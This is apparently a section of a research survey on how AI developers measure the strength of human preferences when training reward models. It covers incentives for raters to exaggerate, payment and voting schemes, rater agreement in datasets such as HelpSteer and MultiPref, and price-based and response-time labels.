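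The last assumption removes much of the reason for measuring strength. If adding humor never reduces detail, the developer doesn't need to know which matters more. With precise estimates, the method takes a majority vote on each feature, turning it up if most raters like it and down if most dislike it. The earlier example violates this assumption because its only two answers force a trade-off between humor and detail.

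Under the theorem, the model also approaches the best average utility as the numbers of raters and labels grow. The proof relies on the median being close to the average. This assumption is reasonable if raters' weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares far more than everyone else. In the Pell Grant example, where eighty raters report −1 and twenty report +10, the median is −1 and the average is +1.2.

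### When raters want to be the one who counts

Hao and Duan reach a different conclusion about the median because they assume a different motive. In their model, raters give feedback over many rounds. Each reports a probability between 0 and 1 that one answer is better than another, and each wants as much influence as possible over all the rounds. Under a median rule, only the middle report counts, so every rater wants to be in the middle. If the others all report 0.4, a rater who believes 0.7 will never be in the middle by reporting it, and has a better chance by reporting 0.4 too. All the reports then converge on a single number, which may not match any rater's real opinion.

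Moulin assumes that raters want the result to be close to their own view, while Hao and Duan assume that raters want the developer to use their report, even if it is false. The second motive seems more natural for a contractor whose future work depends on looking reliable than for someone who cares how the model behaves. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies the same repeated game with workers who seek either influence or payment.

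Hao and Duan's solution is to weight raters by their past accuracy. After each round, the developer tests the model on customers, sees which answers they prefer, and reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the average squared error of that rater's reports. Raters then do best by reporting honestly. For example, a rater who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.21 after reporting 0.7, and 0.30 after reporting 1. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the weights came to match the raters' accuracy.

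Under this method, raters report what they expect customers to choose instead of what they want themselves, and a rater with unusual tastes loses influence unless they set those tastes aside. The method could help a developer find raters who predict customers' choices well, but it can't measure how strongly a minority prefers an answer.

### Charging for influence

Another approach lets people report strong preferences but charges them for the effect of their reports. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine several groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share one model and each report a reward function. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. If it sees some value in every answer but prefers some to others, it can always gain by understating how much it likes its least favorite one.

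Sun and colleagues adapt a method from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the loss that their participation causes everyone else. Suppose two raters each value answer A at $2 more than B, and a third values B at $3 more than A. If all three report honestly, A wins by $4 to $3. If the third rater claims $5 instead, B wins and the other two lose $4 between them, so the third rater owes $4 for an improvement worth only $3 to them. A rater who really valued B at $5 more would still gain after paying the $4. Honest raters sometimes pay too. When all three are honest, each of A's supporters owes $1, because without that supporter B would have won by $3 to $2.

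To work out a group's charge, the developer must know which model it would have trained without that group, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved partway through the main run. This requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can make a charge negative, in which case the developer pays the group.

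The researchers tested the charges with Llama-2 7B and pairs of simulated groups. In one test, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. They had one group either overstate its size or exaggerate how far its preferences differed from the other group's. Either lie gave that group a model it liked better, and the charges removed the gain. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works on a real language model, but it involved no people deciding whether to lie.

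Charges work better for hospitals buying a service than for contractors, who would have to accept deductions from their wages. Charges also favor richer groups. A developer could offer paid raters bonuses instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to older payment schemes that encourage honest opinions when nobody can check them against a right answer. In one of them, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and guess how others will answer, and they are rewarded if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted.

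### Giving everyone the same budget

Instead of using money, a developer can give each rater a fixed number of credits to spend on strong grades. The simplest version charges one credit per step on the scale, but this encourages raters to spend everything on a few pairs and nothing on the rest. Quadratic voting charges the square of the number of votes, so "slightly better" would cost 1 credit, "better" 4 and "much better" 9. Each step costs more than the last (1, then 3, then 5), so a rater takes it only if the preference is strong enough.

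Suppose each rater has 300 credits for 100 pairs. They could grade 10 pairs "much better", 40 "better" and 50 "slightly better", which would use 90 + 160 + 50 = 300 credits. Grading every pair "much better" would take 900. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this kind of budget with ordinary score voting, where votes are "free" and nothing discourages extreme scores.

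Georgescu and colleagues cite a proof by Lalley and Weyl that, when people buy votes with money, charging the square of the number of votes is the only pricing rule that leads to the option with the highest total utility. The proof assumes that voters agree on how likely one extra vote is to change the result. Giving everyone equal credits instead of money removes the advantage of wealth but, like rescaling, hides whether one person has more at stake overall.

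The assumption about the chance of changing the result is a serious problem for AI training, because some results are obvious in advance. Nobody would need to spend 9 credits rejecting "#NAME?", since everybody else will reject it too. A strategic rater would spend 1 credit there and save the rest for closer contests, and the developer would conclude that a complete failure hardly matters. A budget could therefore reduce exaggeration and still misrepresent the trade-offs between prompts.

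Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting. One person spends 9 credits to cast three votes, but three people casting one vote each spend only 3 credits in total. A group can therefore save credits by spreading its votes evenly among its members, and one person can do the same by opening three accounts.

Other researchers accept that raters will sometimes gain by lying and try to limit how much. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and gives a bound on how much groups can gain by misreporting their preferences.

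### Who would exaggerate

Contractors who label answers for a wage probably have little reason to exaggerate to influence the model. They gain almost nothing if the finished model is slightly more formal, and they could lose their work if a reviewer finds that they ignored the instructions. Their incentives are to work fast, agree with the reviewer and look decisive. These incentives can also distort grades, but they don't push the model toward anyone's goals. A contractor with strong political views may be an exception. The survey of economics lists ideological motives, along with inattention and strategy, among the reasons labels can't always be taken at face value.

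The risk is higher when a developer collects feedback from users or the public. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its products, and campaigners on either side of a contested issue might want it to repeat their arguments. Such groups can coordinate and may study how the developer counts their feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to this kind of manipulation among the field's open problems.

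An organized group may gain more from opening extra accounts than from exaggerating on a strength scale. On a three-level scale, exaggerating a slight preference triples its weight. Opening two more accounts has the same effect, works equally well with binary labels, and has no upper limit. Failing to stop people from opening many accounts is therefore a bigger problem for a developer than exaggerated grades.

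Developers can try to screen users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This should catch careless users, but it would catch fewer strategic ones, who can choose sensibly on ordinary prompts and lie only on the few they care about.

Rating websites provide real evidence of distorted scores, though the causes are different. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) cites a study in which more than 90% of eBay sellers had ratings at least 98% positive. It also reports that almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged 4.5 stars or more, and that an Uber driver averaging 4.6 risked losing access to the platform. On the freelancing site oDesk, average ratings rose by a whole star in seven years, more than better work could explain. The researchers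 cited in the paper attribute such inflation to fear of retaliation, social pressure, and a norm that any acceptable service deserves five stars.

Little of this applies to AI feedback, because a language model can't retaliate or lose its income. If a rater is equally generous to both answers, the difference between the scores stays the same unless both reach the top of the scale. Some apparent extremism also comes from who chooses to rate. Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024), in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*, found that Yelp users with fewer than five ratings gave mostly five stars, with a second large peak at one star. They connect this with earlier findings that people with average experiences often don't bother to review. A developer who relies on feedback buttons could see the same pattern even if no one exaggerates.

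These sites also show that wording can reduce rating inflation. Garg and Johari analyzed a randomized trial on a large online labor market, where clients rated freelancers with stars and also answered a new question. For that question, some clients chose from descriptions such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired". While 80.6% of freelancers received the top star rating, fewer than 35.8% received the top description. The descriptions were also more informative, since clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire someone after giving the top description than after giving the top star rating. Garg and Johari suggest that people are more reluctant to be dishonest when a rating has a specific meaning. A developer could, for example, define "much better" as "the other answer could cause harm or is useless". That might reduce exaggeration by ordinary raters, but probably not by a company with money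 at stake.

The research on strategic AI feedback consists largely of proofs and simulations. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct examples, Hao and Duan generate their raters at random, and Sun and colleagues program the lies themselves. These studies show that raters can gain by exaggerating, but not how often real raters exaggerate or by how much. A developer could find out by telling a random half of its raters that stronger grades have more influence on the model, and checking whether they choose the strongest grades more often than the other half.

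## How reliably people report strength, and what their disagreement means

Even raters who don't want to exaggerate can give unreliable grades. Two people with the same preference may pick different points on a scale, one person may grade the same pair differently on another day, and the question's format can change the answer.

### Separate scores and direct comparisons

*Peering Through Preferences* compared two ways of collecting feedback on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item and turned the scores into preferences, so that an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, which the paper reports as ratings and rankings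 disagreeing about 60% of the time.

Most of these conflicts were mild, with one method giving a tie and the other a winner on 45% of pairs. The methods picked opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs, and when both picked a winner, they picked the same one 66% of the time. But two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and wins would match on about 33% of pairs, so the methods' 40.6% agreement isn't far above chance.

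Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, since different people gave the scores and the comparisons. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 gave both for 42,000 pairs, and its scores and comparisons disagreed on 58% of them. GPT-4's disagreed on 50% in a smaller test. For both people and GPT-3.5, the gap between the two answers' scores was largest on pairs where the two methods agreed, so the choice of method seems to matter most when the answers are close.

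The format people used to judge answers also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When people compared the chosen answers directly with a reference answer, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on scores. A developer testing which kind of label works better could therefore get opposite results from two reasonable tests.

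Scores and comparisons fit together much better when the same raters give both. NVIDIA's raters gave both in the same task for HelpSteer2, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the final preference grade and the difference in helpfulness scores. That consistency may be partly artificial, because the figure comes from averaged grades with outliers removed, and because a rater who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second.

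### Honest differences in scale use

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The same experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared paintings in pairs, choosing a winner or a tie. This produced 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparisons.

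The researchers point out that some people use the ends of a score scale more than others. If one expert gives many more 1s and 5s than another, measuring preference strength by subtracting one painting's score from another's makes the first expert's preferences look stronger, even if the two experts feel the same way about each painting.

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. The researchers made one ranking of the paintings from each expert's scores and another from their comparisons, then measured how well the experts' rankings matched using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and it stayed higher when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments from each format. Differences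 in how experts use the scale can explain only part of the gap, because an expert who stretches the scale still puts the paintings in the same order, except where paintings tie at 1 or 5.

This study compares judging answers in pairs with scoring them separately. It doesn't compare binary with graded pairs, so it isn't evidence that asking "how much better?" makes a comparison less reliable. Raters probably use the scale inconsistently when they grade pairs too, but because they see both answers, they at least don't have to remember what a 4 meant for earlier ones.

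Zhao, Lin and colleagues also found a use for the less reliable scores. Comparisons put the paintings in order but gave no fixed unit, so the researchers used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as anchors for the 1-to-5 scale. With the anchors, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. A developer could try something similar by collecting mostly binary labels and having raters carefully score a few reference answers. The anchors set a common scale for the experts' judgments, but they don't show that a step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5.

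### How well raters agree on grades

The usual measure of agreement on graded pairs is quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the average squared difference between two raters' grades with the average expected if the grades were matched at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table also includes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs in which four raters judged each pair, either calling it a tie or rating one answer slightly or significantly better.

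| Data | What is compared | Filtering | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Graded comparisons | None | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Differences between separate scores | None | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded comparisons | None | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded comparisons | Outlying grades and widely split pairs removed | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded comparisons | Pairs averaging zero also removed | 0.878 |
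| HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded comparisons | Outlying grades and widely split pairs removed | 0.890 |

The first two figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual labels behind both datasets, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues (2024, 2025). A kappa of 0.489 is moderate agreement, meaning that the average squared distance between two raters is 51% of what chance would produce. It is higher than the 0.389 from subtracting HelpSteer2's separate scores. The two scales have different numbers of steps, so the kappas aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is in the same direction as in the painting study.

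The high kappas after filtering, 0.878 and 0.890, mostly reflect the filter rather than the raters, because NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest grades produces agreement by itself. Suppose five people grade every pair at random from −3 to 3, with no zero. At least three grades must fall on the same side of zero, and grades on one side never span more than two points, so every pair would pass NVIDIA's two-point limit. By a rough calculation, the kappa of the remaining grades would be about 0.8 or higher. Real raters clearly did better than random, since their kappa before filtering was 0.489.

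These figures combine agreement on direction with agreement on strength, and neither HelpSteer paper reports direction separately. When one rater gives +1 and another gives +3, kappa falls at least as much as when they give +1 and −1, even though only the first pair agrees on which answer is better. For comparison, workers in *Peering Through Preferences* who chose only a direction or a tie matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

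Khorasani and colleagues tried to check how strength relates to direction in HelpSteer3. They set aside one rater's grade and looked at pairs where the remaining raters all preferred the same answer. The rater they had set aside agreed on direction 96.35% of the time when the remaining grades averaged 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when those grades were stronger. NVIDIA's filter guarantees the 100% figure because it removes pairs whose grades span three points or more. For example, if two raters give +2 and a third gives −1, NVIDIA drops the pair. A third rater can disagree in the released data only if the other two both gave the weakest grade. Testing whether strong grades are easier to reproduce would require the unfiltered labels.

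HelpSteer2 offers slight evidence that weak grades are less dependable. Its raters preferred the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. Most of that difference came from pairs where raters called one answer "slightly better": they chose the second on 18.5% of all pairs and the first on 14.8%. Raters may lean toward the answer they read last when they see little difference between the two, though Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

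### How much grades add to binary labels

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) measures how much information raters' grades add to their binary choices in HelpSteer3. It uses one rater's binary choice to predict which answer the majority preferred, then adds that rater's grade to see how much the prediction improves. The improvement is modest, and the survey concludes that binary preferences already capture most of the information needed.

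This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of target. The target is the majority preference, which comes from the same binary choices that the analysis uses to predict it, including the rater's own. A grade can improve the prediction only by indicating that the rater might be in the minority, as a weak grade might. The target doesn't record how much better the answer was, so even a perfect measure of preference strength would add little on this test if raters mostly agreed on which answer was better.

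Another result in the survey is more favorable to grades. Raters had to explain their choices in a sentence or two, and a simple statistical model could predict the strength of the grade from these explanations. The explanations gave 0.89 bits of information about strength beyond what the direction of the preference gave, out of a maximum of about 1.6 bits for three levels. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among raters, this fell to roughly zero. The grades were therefore not arbitrary, although some of the connection may be trivial, since a rater who ticks "much better" may well write the same words in the explanation.

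### Divided or indifferent

Low agreement isn't always a fault in the labels. Suppose ten raters compare two answers and split evenly. Grades can show whether they care:

| | Divided raters | Nearly indifferent raters |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Five at +3, five at −3 | Five at +1, five at −1 |
| Binary labels | 5 to 5 | 5 to 5 |
| Average grade | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of grade, ignoring direction | 3 | 1 |

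Either answer will strongly disappoint half the raters in the first group, so it might be better for the model to ask what the user wants. A developer can give the second group either answer. Binary labels can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can graded labels once the developer has averaged them. To keep this information, a developer has to store every rater's grade or at least record the spread of the grades.

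Real raters are often divided in this way. Zhang and colleagues found that some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they counted a difference of two or more points between the answers' separate scores as a strong preference. They needed the original labels because the released version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

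Among the disputed pairs sorted by cause, length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Factual mistakes and other errors contributed in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively, though a pair could have several causes. Discarding disputed pairs as noise would be right only for the minority that come from errors raters missed.

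However, a large spread doesn't prove that a group is divided. Ten raters who hardly cared could produce the grades in the first column by pressing the outermost buttons out of habit or to gain influence. A developer should compare each grade with the same rater's usual grades before drawing strong conclusions from it.

Grades also don't show whether the losing answer was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, which a method that keeps only the most accepted answer would hide. On a question about the year of Malaysia's independence, for instance, both 1957 and 1963 can be right, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

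The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study therefore doesn't establish that particular groups backed particular answers. It does show that people readily accept several answers when they don't have to choose one. If they must choose between two answers they find acceptable, their choices can easily look like a conflict.

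### Disagreement in trained models

A reward model trained on numerical labels can still fail to recognize disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2 scores that combined the raters' labels. When raters agreed on which answer was better, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart. The gap was still 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to favor one answer in a strongly disputed pair almost as much as it favors an answer that raters agree is better.

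Training on every rater's label separately didn't solve the problem either, because a standard reward model still gives each answer only one number. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at telling pairs that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. Given one pair of each type, these models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to identify the one that raters disagreed about.

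*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared models trained with different rating scales and different ways of combining raters, ranging from consensus-based methods to ones that preserve disagreement. According to Chua and colleagues, it showed that both choices can change how the trained model behaves. The two choices are easy to confuse. A developer who replaces a two-point scale with a five-point one and then averages the raters gets finer labels but loses the record of who disagreed. Keeping every two-point label separate preserves a 5-to-5 split but doesn't record how strongly either side preferred its answer.

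### Answers without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no preference to report, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Surveys since the 1960s have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, sometimes to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several issues were only weakly related to the answers they had given months earlier. People also make up preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so they may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. This may explain part of what *Peering Through Preferences* observed.

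The researchers looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers on a scale of up to 100. They found 44 cases where someone scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real preference and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, since the sample contained only inconsistent scores.

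The wording of a prompt also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons between prompts with equivalent meanings.

Errors like these matter more if they don't cancel out, and in PluriHarms they may not. Less consistent raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic bias. The pattern could also arise because raters who find nearly everything harmful give scores close to 100 every time, which leaves them little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent raters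 would select for strictness rather than reliability.

The argument is weaker for graded pairs than for scores out of 100. A rater would find it hard to give "Hi there!" a number, but would reliably prefer it to "#NAME?". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about judgments of political neutrality, harm or emotional support, where a developer might most want to know how much is at stake.

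For those questions, asking about strength could help or hurt. A binary label forces a rater without a preference to pick an answer, and that choice counts as much as any other. A graded scale lets the same rater choose "slightly better", but they may still choose a stronger grade. The person who scored a greeting as 10, 50 and 100 used both the low and high ends of the scale. If raters answer this way, a developer who weights labels by grade would give careless answers extra influence.

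A "no preference" option would help some raters avoid inventing a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can change the results dramatically. NVIDIA, however, left out ties to make its raters look harder at small differences. Both effects are plausible. Leaving out ties may work better when the answers differ in a factual detail that a careful reader would find, and allowing them may work better when the rater has no view on the difference.

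To tell whether a grade reflects a lasting preference, a developer has to collect it more than once. The developer could show each rater a small share of pairs again some weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order. If raters nearly always repeat a choice they called "much better" and often reverse one they called "slightly better", the grades contain real information. If they reverse strong choices as often as weak ones, the developer should ignore the grades. Developers can't run this test on most existing data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, widely used datasets rarely include two judgments of the same answer by the same person.

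## Measuring strength by price, time and second comparisons

Developers can measure the strength of a preference without asking for a grade such as "much better". Researchers have asked raters to name a price, timed their choices, and asked them which of two preferences is stronger.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 prices in a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Raters saw a prompt with two answers from Chatbot Arena or Anthropic's 2022 data, ranked the answers, and entered the most they would willingly pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. For some labels, raters instead judged the value of each improvement relative to a reference improvement, whose value was set at 1.

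The five raters were undergraduates and experienced freelancers. They earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. They said informally that giving both a choice and a price took 6% to 10% longer than giving a choice alone. On a small set of pairs labeled by more than one rater, they agreed about 67% of the time. In the training data, each pair has a price from only one rater.

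Prices measure how many times stronger one preference is than another only if an extra dollar is always worth the same to a rater, as Whitfill and Slocum assume. They also put raters on a common scale by dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the prices vary.

Training then tries to make each reward gap equal to the price:

loss = (reward gap − price)²

The price-based loss pushes the gap between two answers' scores toward the price, in proportion to how far the gap is from it. At a gap of zero, it pushes 49 times as hard on the "#NAME?" pair, priced at 6.34, as on the nuclear family pair, priced at 0.13. The Bradley–Terry loss would push equally on both. The price-based push stops when the gap reaches the price and reverses if the gap grows beyond it. A drawback is that a single mistyped price can produce a very strong push. Whitfill and Slocum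 mostly apply the price-based loss to DPO's implicit scores.

Raters stated these prices but didn't pay them, so the prices may be subject to what economists call hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Whitfill and Slocum consider this difference minor, citing a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues. If raters doubled every price, the bias would be harmless, because the same model would still be best. But uneven exaggeration could change which model is best. For example, a rater might triple the price of a medical correction because a low figure sounds callous, but report honest prices for style.

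Raters also have to imagine wanting the answer. A rater who doesn't program would pay nothing for an explanation of data structures, so a price of 6.34 is probably a guess at what it would be worth to someone who had asked for it.

### What training on prices achieved

Whitfill and Slocum first tested how well models could predict prices held out of training. A model trained on prices had a 56% smaller squared error than one trained by ordinary DPO. This test favors the model trained on prices, since its training minimizes the same kind of error. When such a model can't predict which answer is better, it learns to output a gap near zero, which reduces the error even if the model has learned nothing about strength. A correlation between predicted and stated strengths would have been a fairer test.

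They also found that the distribution of prices was more sharply peaked than a logistic curve, and they count this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence seems weak, because the model's logistic curve describes how choices vary for a given gap between two answers and doesn't predict how many pairs have large or small gaps.

In their first training experiment, which is the most informative, raters considered two models whose answers differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they chose an answer and gave a price, then they said which model they preferred overall. Each training method used the prompt-level labels to set a mix of the two models, and succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the rater preferred. Training on prices succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%.

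The methods favored different models in only 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that raters were indifferent between the models in 12 of those. In the other 36, the price method was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is direct evidence that the strengths people report match their own trade-offs, which the case for a single judge depends on. But the raters had just typed in the prices and may have added them up to choose a model. The researchers also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may make the price method's advantage look larger than it is.

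In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters. For the price method, it supplied the exact difference in score between two answers, and for DPO, only which one scored higher. Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on each set of labels and scored the results with the same reward model. The price method's improvement over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's, and it scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with small differences, and the price method's advantage came from pairs with larger ones. Because the labels had no human error, the experiment shows how much perfect measurements of strength would help, and real prices would presumably help less.

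The third experiment used the prices given by human raters. Whitfill and Slocum checked how often each trained model scored the rater's preferred answer higher on held-out pairs. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rate the importance of the difference between the two answers in each pair and classify it as one of substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
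| Preferred answer scored higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The price method was less accurate on style but somewhat more accurate on substance, which fits the theory. However, plain accuracy was close to chance for both methods, so neither had learned much about which answers raters preferred. The style percentages equal 6/9 and 5/9, so the style group may have had as few as nine pairs. The two methods scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

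The results also vary widely with DPO's drift constant, β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, plain accuracy was 65.0% for the price method and 50.0% for DPO, and at 0.25 it was 34.0% for both. A model that had learned nothing should score about 50%, so 34% is hard to explain unless the test set was small or something else went wrong. The price method was never behind DPO on the three measures that Whitfill and Slocum repeated, weighted and unweighted. But changing β moved the price method's plain accuracy by 31 points, far more than the half-point gap between the methods in the table.

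### How a fast choice could indicate a strong preference

Recording how long a rater takes to choose requires no extra question. Psychologists often describe choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person keeps a running tally of the evidence for one option over the other, starting at zero. The tally drifts toward the preferred option at a speed equal to the strength of the preference, while random noise pushes it in either direction. The person chooses an option when the tally reaches that option's threshold. A stronger preference therefore produces faster and more consistent choices.

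If we ignore decision times, the drift-diffusion model gives the same choice rates as the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward gap equal to twice the threshold multiplied by the drift speed. The table shows the average decision time, in arbitrary units, for several reward gaps with a threshold of 1.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
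| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Gaps of 6 and 12 are almost impossible to tell apart from choices, but the average time for the larger gap is half as long. We can also calculate strength directly. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then:

strength of preference for A = threshold × average choice ÷ average time

Several researchers have built training methods on this relationship. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and times in a loss designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the rewards. In experiments on image preferences, this method significantly outperformed methods that used only choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to a new type of rater from a few labeled examples. It proves that binary labels alone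 are not enough to adapt to every type, but that binary labels with response times are. The method averages over several raters who share the same preferences.

The drift-diffusion model does not solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem with obvious but trivial differences, because response time, like choice rates, depends partly on how easy the comparison is. A rater can spot a misspelled word and reject that answer in a second or two, but may need a minute to notice that an answer gives a dangerous dose. Response time would therefore make the spelling error look more important.

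### Comparing times within one rater

Response times also vary for reasons unrelated to preference. Long answers take longer to read, and some people read faster or check more carefully. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed raters' mouse movements as they read and found that some raters re-read much more than others. About 18% of raters went back and forth between the two answers.

Kaufmann and colleagues designed their method, ResponseRank, to handle such differences. It groups comparisons, for example by rater and text length, and ranks the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest. Only the order matters, so a slow reader's times don't look like weak preferences, and one long pause has little effect.

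ResponseRank then fits reward gaps that make these rankings likely. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Each comparison's probability of ranking first is e^gap divided by the sum of e^gap over all entries in the group. The same rule then applies to second place among the remaining entries, and so on. Every ranking ends with a dummy entry whose gap is fixed at zero, so the reward model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one.

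Suppose a rater makes one fast choice and one slow one. If the reward model gives both pairs a gap of 1, the observed ranking has a probability of 31%. If the gaps are instead 1.5 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one, the probability rises to 39%, so training favors a larger gap for the fast choice. Under ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the same change would lower the probability of the two choices from 53% to 51%. When a group contains only one comparison, the two methods are identical.

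In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues gave artificial raters different speeds and measured how closely the sizes of the learned gaps matched the true ones. When the raters followed the drift-diffusion model, the correlation rose from 0.50 with Bradley–Terry to 0.56 with ResponseRank. When the times were less noisy, it rose from 0.53 to 0.68. A simpler method that converted times directly into strengths, without adjusting for differences in speed, did worse than ignoring the times.

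The results with real raters were disappointing. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, which records how long each rater spent on each comparison. They grouped the comparisons by rater and by eight levels of text length, and ranked them two at a time. They also tried other signals of strength in place of time. The scores below are from RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick out better answers.

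| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Rater's grade (slight or clear) | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both did worse than leaving strength out. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the cause is how MultiPref measured time, because its timer also covered grading the strength of the preference, judging the answers on separate qualities and writing justifications. That is plausible, and a fair test would time only the choice. This result is negative and comes from real AI answers, while the positive results above come from simulated raters.

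The gain from raters' own grades was too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement helped more, but the agreement score was calculated from four labels per pair, while the Bradley–Terry model was trained on one. We would need to compare it with ordinary training on all four labels. The agreement score also counted a clear preference twice as much as a slight one, so it partly measured stated strength.

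### Timing raters who disagree

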